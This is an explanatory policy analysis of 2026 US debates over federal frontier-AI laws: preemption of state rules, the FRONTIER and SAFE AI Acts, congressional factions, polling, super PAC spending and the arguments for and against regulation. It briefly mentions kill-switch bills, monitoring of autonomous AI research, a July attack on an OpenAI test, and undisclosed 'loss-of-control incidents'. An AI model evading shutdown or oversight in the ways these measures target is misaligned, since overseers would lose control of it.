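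Courts might read the clause more broadly. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law barring chatbots from encouraging self-harm might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its chatbot, even if the law mentioned only chatbots already on the market. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, and might override many states' chatbot laws.

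Technology firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). NetChoice, an industry group, supported the effort but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Labor unions also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Republican Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

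Safety groups liked some of the federal rules but objected to overriding state laws in exchange for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

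#### The narrower ban in H.R. 9925

Seven weeks later, the sponsors narrowed it. The text of H.R. 9925 from Lori Trahan's office (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It expressly leaves states free to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Bullock, who had said that trading state rules for federal rules on the same subjects would be reasonable, endorsed the July bill.

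The new clause covers fewer subjects, but it has no end date, so the ban could last much longer. The word "new" is also ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations because it was already in force. The sponsors clearly meant to displace SB 53, since the summary from Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets, but clearer text would avoid a lawsuit. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they are not on the list, which matters because H.R. 9925 has none of its own.

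In exchange, the public would get federal licensing of verifiers and, in California, much faster incident reports. But some companies would have fewer duties than under state law. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $300 million a year on AI would be a large developer under state law and would have to publish a safety framework. The federal bill would not require one, because the company's AI spending over three years would be $900 million, just short of the bill's $1 billion threshold.

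The bill would let states help enforce it. Their attorneys general could request incident and audit reports, and could sue developers for federal fines of up to $1 million a day. This protects the public if federal officials ignore a violation. But a suit by the US Attorney General would pause a state's suit over the same violation, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. So an administration friendly to a developer could take over a case and settle it cheaply.

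Another weakness is that the preemption clause has no delayed start, so Illinois could lose the power to require audits long before federally licensed verifiers started auditing.

#### Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Anthropic's October draft would override state laws on the same three subjects as H.R. 9925 but leave child safety and civil rights laws in place, according to Stanciuc. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, according to Hashim. Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

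Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and lawsuits under state common law, and resolved ambiguities in the states' favor. Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's promise to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its model. The change on evaluator standards would matter more, because the draft contains none.

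Cimino compared the approach to nuclear safety, where federal law also overrides state rules. The comparison weakens the case for Anthropic's draft, because a nuclear plant cannot operate without a federal license and the draft would not require one for a model. The draft therefore did not meet the company's own standard that a federal law must be rigorous to override state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. Courts could still strike down a state rule that made it impossible to obey federal law or obstructed that law's purpose. If federal evaluators cleared a model and a state banned it, the developer would probably sue on those grounds.

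### The case for one national market

Obernolte and Trahan argued in June that innovators should not have to navigate "dozens of different legal regimes", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot cheaply build a separate version for California, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. This is a serious objection to SB 27, the California bill that would cap the computing power used for AI research, because the cap would slow products sold in the other 49 states, whose voters had no say in it.

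The objection is much weaker against the three existing laws. Their disclosure rules are almost identical, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours generally meets all three deadlines. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 proposals, but H.R. 9925 covers only catastrophic risk, so it would still allow most of them. The bill would therefore do little to reduce the current patchwork of state laws, though it would do more to prevent a future one.

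The June draft would probably displace SB 27 entirely, since the bill's cap on computing power directly regulates model development. H.R. 9925 does not list limits on computing power, so the cap might survive under that bill. But H.R. 9925 would bar states from requiring outside verification of many developer obligations related to catastrophic risk, so California might keep its cap but lose the independent checks that make it enforceable.

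### The case for federal responsibility

A state cannot run a classified test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons or compare the model's hacking ability with a foreign government's. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the expertise and constitutional authority for such work. Bullock also argues that it should start building the capacity now because it cannot do so in a crisis. Experience in Illinois and California supports this, since neither state can easily judge whether a company's safety work is good enough.

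But this is an argument for a federal law, which Congress could pass without overriding state laws. CAISI could test a model for dangerous knowledge whether or not New York also received incident reports about it. Duplicate reports are a small burden for a frontier developer, and a second regulator is useful if the first is slow or unwilling to act. Federal capacity is also still small, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would oversee the new rules, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

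### A minimum that becomes a maximum

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". States raised that floor in about a year, as California required disclosure, New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. The federal sponsors then copied some of the wording of California's SB 53 almost exactly, but Congress would have had no working state laws to copy if the 2025 freeze had passed.

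Bullock mainly fears that a federal override would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI may be much more dangerous. Congress rarely revisits a subject quickly, so a compromise written for the models of 2026 could last for years. H.R. 9925 partly addresses this by letting Commerce strengthen the minimum requirements for safety frameworks without a new statute. Anthropic's draft would not allow this, so Carson's objection applies most strongly to that draft.

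Congress could leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, as AVERI proposes, and restore the states' power if the federal program lapsed. This would keep most of the benefits of a national standard. A three-year expiration date, as in the June draft, would also force Congress to reconsider the bargain.

Supporters also argue that preemption can win votes for federal AI rules. Cimino says some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about any AI law that does not also limit regulation. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan got substantial federal rules in return for accepting it. However, the governors' opposition in 2025 and Roy's in 2026 show that preemption also loses Republican votes. Trump asked Congress in June for a law that would supersede state rules, and his support may depend on preemption more than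 any other Republican's.

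## Who supports federal rules, who resists them, and their arguments

President Trump can bargain over preemption because the groups that support federal AI rules want different things, and none of them has the votes to pass a bill alone.

### Four groups and their opponents

The divisions below are rough, and some members belong in more than one group.

| Group | Main aims | Republicans | Democrats and independents |
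|---|---|---|---|
| Defense and China hawks | Limits on chip sales to China; protection of models from theft | Jim Banks, Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts, Roger Wicker | Chuck Schumer, Mark Kelly |
| Critics of large technology companies | Compulsory tests; liability for harm | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn | Richard Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Elizabeth Warren |
| Supporters of limited technical rules | Audits, incident reports, off switches, a permanent testing center | Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran, Todd Young, John Thune | Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu, George Whitesides, Amy Klobuchar |
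| Supporters of a pause | A halt to the most advanced development | No leading advocate | Bernie Sanders, Elissa Slotkin |

The hawks worry mostly about a foreign rival, so their bills place few requirements on American developers. The critics of large companies distrust the developers. Roll Call reported that Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted to "put a little more process around it".

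Members who want limited rules usually propose one safeguard at a time. A bill from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes George Whitesides' bill with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, to monitor how well frontier models can do AI research on their own. Modest bills have the best record of becoming law. The Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page lists 15 enacted since 2019, including one that launched a national research initiative and one on the government's own use of AI. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy stand between this group and advocates of a pause, because their SAFE AI Act would let officials block models and limit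 how fast they improve.

Sanders, the Vermont independent, has declared AI a national emergency and wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Support for a pause extends beyond progressives. Slotkin, a moderate Democrat and former CIA analyst, compares AI to nuclear technology and wants a House-Senate committee like the one Congress formed in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. In September, Sanders and Trahan spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" that also featured Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, though the three have not backed a common bill.

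The most powerful opponents of federal rules are Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson said of AI companies in September that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, takes a softer position. He rejected Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, and wanted the industry to write standards first and Congress to turn some of them into law. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He distrusts the process because technology executives both write the rules and fund the politicians.

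### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

In November, members from several of these groups formed the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. The three co-chairs bring the total to 29, including eight Republicans, three of whom represent Utah.

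The caucus's Democrats range from Greg Casar and Ro Khanna on the party's left to Josh Gottheimer near its center. The caucus also includes the lead sponsors of both the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, so its members may find it easier to agree that Congress should act than to choose a bill. The caucus cannot amend or approve legislation, but its members plan to have developers and experts brief Congress soon after serious incidents and to give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute.

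Smalley called the number of Republicans notable, given the White House's opposition to regulation. But the eight are only about 4 percent of House Republicans, while the 21 Democrats are about 10 percent of House Democrats.

### Sponsors and recorded votes

The number of sponsors from each party is one measure of how bipartisan the effort is. The table counts original sponsors, plus Blackburn, who joined S. 2938 later.

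| Bill | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group's bill (2024) | 2 | 3 | None |
| S. 2938, compulsory testing | 2 | 1 | None |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act | 3 | 3 | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | 1 | 2 | None |
| MONITOR Act | 0 | 1 | None |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip exports | 3 | 3 | 42–2 in a House committee, on the House version |

The first five bills, which deal with frontier developers, had eight Republican sponsors and ten from the Democratic side. The split is nearly even, but the 18 sponsors are a small share of Congress's 535 voting members.

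Recorded votes show much broader agreement on other subjects. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns Chinese companies renting American chips, by 369 to 22. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on state AI laws, and the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to make the federal testing center permanent. None of these votes imposed a safety duty on an American AI developer, so they are poor evidence that Congress would require audits or licenses.

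Endorsements have also been a weak predictor of whether bills pass. All 24 members of the 2024 House task force backed the same 14 AI bills, which then stalled, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025).

Members' records suggest that disagreement between the parties is not the main obstacle to federal rules. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security and jobs, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

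### What the polls measure

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 survey of 1,202 adults, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Other pollsters have published results by party, including AP-NORC (reported in Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Fox News (2026).

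| Pollster | Sample | Question, in brief | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | About 1,300 adults, 2026 | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little | 77% | 53% |
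| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Should protecting the public or innovation come first? | 80% protecting the public | 83% | 77% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between these results. Republicans and Democrats differ by 24 points when asked about government regulation, but by only 6 when asked about protecting the public. Republicans seem more likely to support that goal than to trust the government to pursue it.

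The Republican majorities are also less certain than they look. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, their margin would be about 5 points (2.9 × √3), so the true share of Republicans could be just under half.

The AI Policy Institute polled people on a proposal closer to the bills in Congress, a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release. Support was 64 percent among Republicans and 76 percent among Democrats, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The institute favors regulation, and the quoted wording doesn't mention cost or delay, so the result may overstate support.

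Poll results on China depend even more on the choice offered. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 69 percent said it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that this does not show whether people consider staying ahead more important than safety. Fox News had asked 1,001 registered voters to choose in December 2025, and about eight in ten preferred caution to staying ahead.

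None of these questions described an actual bill. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" could be satisfied with the voluntary September accord, the FRONTIER Act's audits, or a licensing requirement.

The polls also cannot show whether a member who blocked a bill would lose votes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But only 1 percent of people surveyed by Cygnal, a Republican firm, said AI drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The caucus's founders cited other midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue. These results can all be true because a voter may care about AI and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

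### Campaign money

AI companies and investors paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, largely through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6. Groups that favored lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that favored stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

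The largest network on the first side, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Another $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The network's backers want a single federal law that overrides state rules. Anthropic funds the rival Public First network, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group supported by technology workers and teachers' unions, campaigns against candidates who benefit from AI industry money.

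Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. In South Carolina, it spent $3.2 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

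Public First's own results cast doubt on that interpretation. Gage names nine of its general-election candidates. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Since the same network backed all nine, their party probably mattered more than its money. All five candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance lost, but four were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The national swing doesn't explain the fifth loss, that of Democrat Jimmy Gomez of California, but a single race is weak evidence.

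### The 2026 elections and the new Congress

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took control of both chambers. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

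The evidence favors Hashim. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but those campaigns were largely about electricity bills and land, so the results are weak evidence of how voters view audits or weapons. Newsweek reported that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had AI booster scores. That figure means little without the number of winning Republicans who had similar scores. One of the 13, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, had asked Trump in a September letter for stronger American coordination with China on AI safety.

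The new majority takes office in January 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Four Republicans who have sponsored AI security bills with Democrats will still be in the Senate: Hawley, Young, Banks and Jerry Moran of Kansas. But a compromise that pleased one might not interest the others, because their bills cover different subjects. Hawley's is about testing American models, Banks's is about chip exports, Young's deal with a testing center and guidance against theft, and Moran's would have created a review office.

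Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because it won with many kinds of candidates and little consensus. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards.

A bill that passes Congress will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. At least 11 Republican senators would have to defy the president. If Democrats hold 261 House seats, the highest number Hashim thought possible the day after the election, 29 House Republicans would have to join them, more than three times the number of Republicans in the AI safety caucus.

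Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027 and thinks Trump could sign it, because the president hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. The companies' shift is the stronger reason, because a bill they openly supported would be harder to dismiss as an attack on the industry. Trump has so far responded to pressure for legislation with a voluntary accord.

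### The case against binding rules

Johnson mainly argues that the United States would "lose our edge to China". A rule that binds only American companies does not make Chinese models safer. If dangerous abilities are coming anyway, it may be better for American defenders to have them first.

How much a federal rule would shrink the American lead over China in AI depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose American developers lead by six months and Chinese developers keep their current pace. If American developers kept working on their next model during a 30-day review of each release, the lead would fall to five months and stay there. A rule that slowed their research by a fifth would shrink the lead by 2.4 months every year and eliminate it in two and a half years. The objection that rules would erode the lead is therefore much weaker against tests and audits than against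 limits on the pace of development.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replies that tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation could slow China enough to let democracies move more slowly too. He would accept a global pause if it included China and outsiders could verify it, but he thinks one unlikely. In the September letter, Fitzpatrick and the other leaders of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) proposed cooperating with China on testing and incident reporting, which would require far less trust than a pause. It is uncertain whether China would cooperate. According to Trump, Chinese President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to impede AI.

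Critics also warn that AI changes too quickly for legislation. The common threshold of 10^26 operations, from President Biden's October 2023 order, supports their argument. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could use about one twenty-seventh of the computation to match a 2023 model trained at the threshold.

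Congress can keep a law from becoming outdated by setting the goal in the statute and letting an agency update the details. But that gives officials more discretion, which many of the critics who warn about outdated rules also oppose. The usual compromise is to let the agency make changes but require public notice, written reasons and court review. Voluntary standards can fall behind too, since the White House's June order still covers only models' cyber abilities.

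Binding rules could also protect the largest companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with annual sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent at one with sales of $100 million. Trump has asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In a more modest case, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

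Thresholds answer the objection well for most startups. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a company to hire a licensed verifier only if it had spent at least $10 billion over three years. The objection still applies to a challenger that has just crossed a threshold, and to developers of open-weight models, who cannot control copies of their work. Campaign donations do not show whether the leading companies expect to benefit, because Anthropic has funded one side and OpenAI's president has funded the other.

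The last major objection is that an official who can stop a product can also demand favors from its maker. A president could delay a critic's model while approving a friend's, and that power would grow more valuable as AI does. The sudden export directive against Anthropic in June is the best evidence that this fear is reasonable.

However, the Commerce Department issued that directive without any law on frontier AI, so blocking legislation leaves the government with broad older powers and few procedures for using them. Roll Call reported that Trahan has argued her bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". A statute restrains officials only if it replaces their improvised use of those powers, as the FRONTIER Act would do for emergency restrictions. Favoritism is a greater worry with a licensing requirement, because officials would have some leverage over every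 new model, and a company in a hurry might give in rather than wait for a court to rule.

### The case for binding rules

An AI company decides how much risk to take, but other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $13 trillion in harm, the value US agencies might place on a million lives. The expected harm is $13 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. Releasing the model is therefore profitable for the company.

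Opponents can fairly reply that outsiders also share the benefits. If customers and the public gained more than $3 billion beyond what they paid, society would gain overall in this example too. Lawsuits and bad publicity also give companies some reason to be careful. But no lawsuit can recover $13 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion, and the company has little incentive to measure the danger to outsiders accurately. The July attack was a small example of such harm, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

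A company that wants to be careful may also fear losing to a less careful competitor. Johnson says companies are free to slow down: "If they want to slow it down, they should." If every developer would prefer a shared slowdown to taking the lead alone, they can slow down without a law, as long as they have a trustworthy way to check on one another. If even one would rather take the lead, its promise to slow down means little without a penalty for breaking it, and the others have reason to keep going.

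Some evidence supports each possibility. Amodei has promised to slow Anthropic's most advanced development, and six companies signed the September accord, so competitors can agree on something. But Anthropic's internal wait of 14 days is short enough to do the company little harm, and Amodei still wants strong regulation to support a longer slowdown. A law could also cover companies that did not sign the accord.

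Supporters also argue that voluntary promises fail. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations wrote that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents". They argued that voluntary audits would cover only what the companies allowed.

The letter does not name a specific promise that a company broke. Voluntary cooperation has also achieved a good deal, including CAISI's tests of unreleased models. The July attack showed that OpenAI had poor control over its test and was slow to notice the breach, but it did not show that the company broke a commitment.

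The argument is stronger as a complaint about verification, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company that reports on itself has kept its commitments. It is too early to say the September accord has failed, but the companies that signed it have not agreed to publish their auditors' findings.
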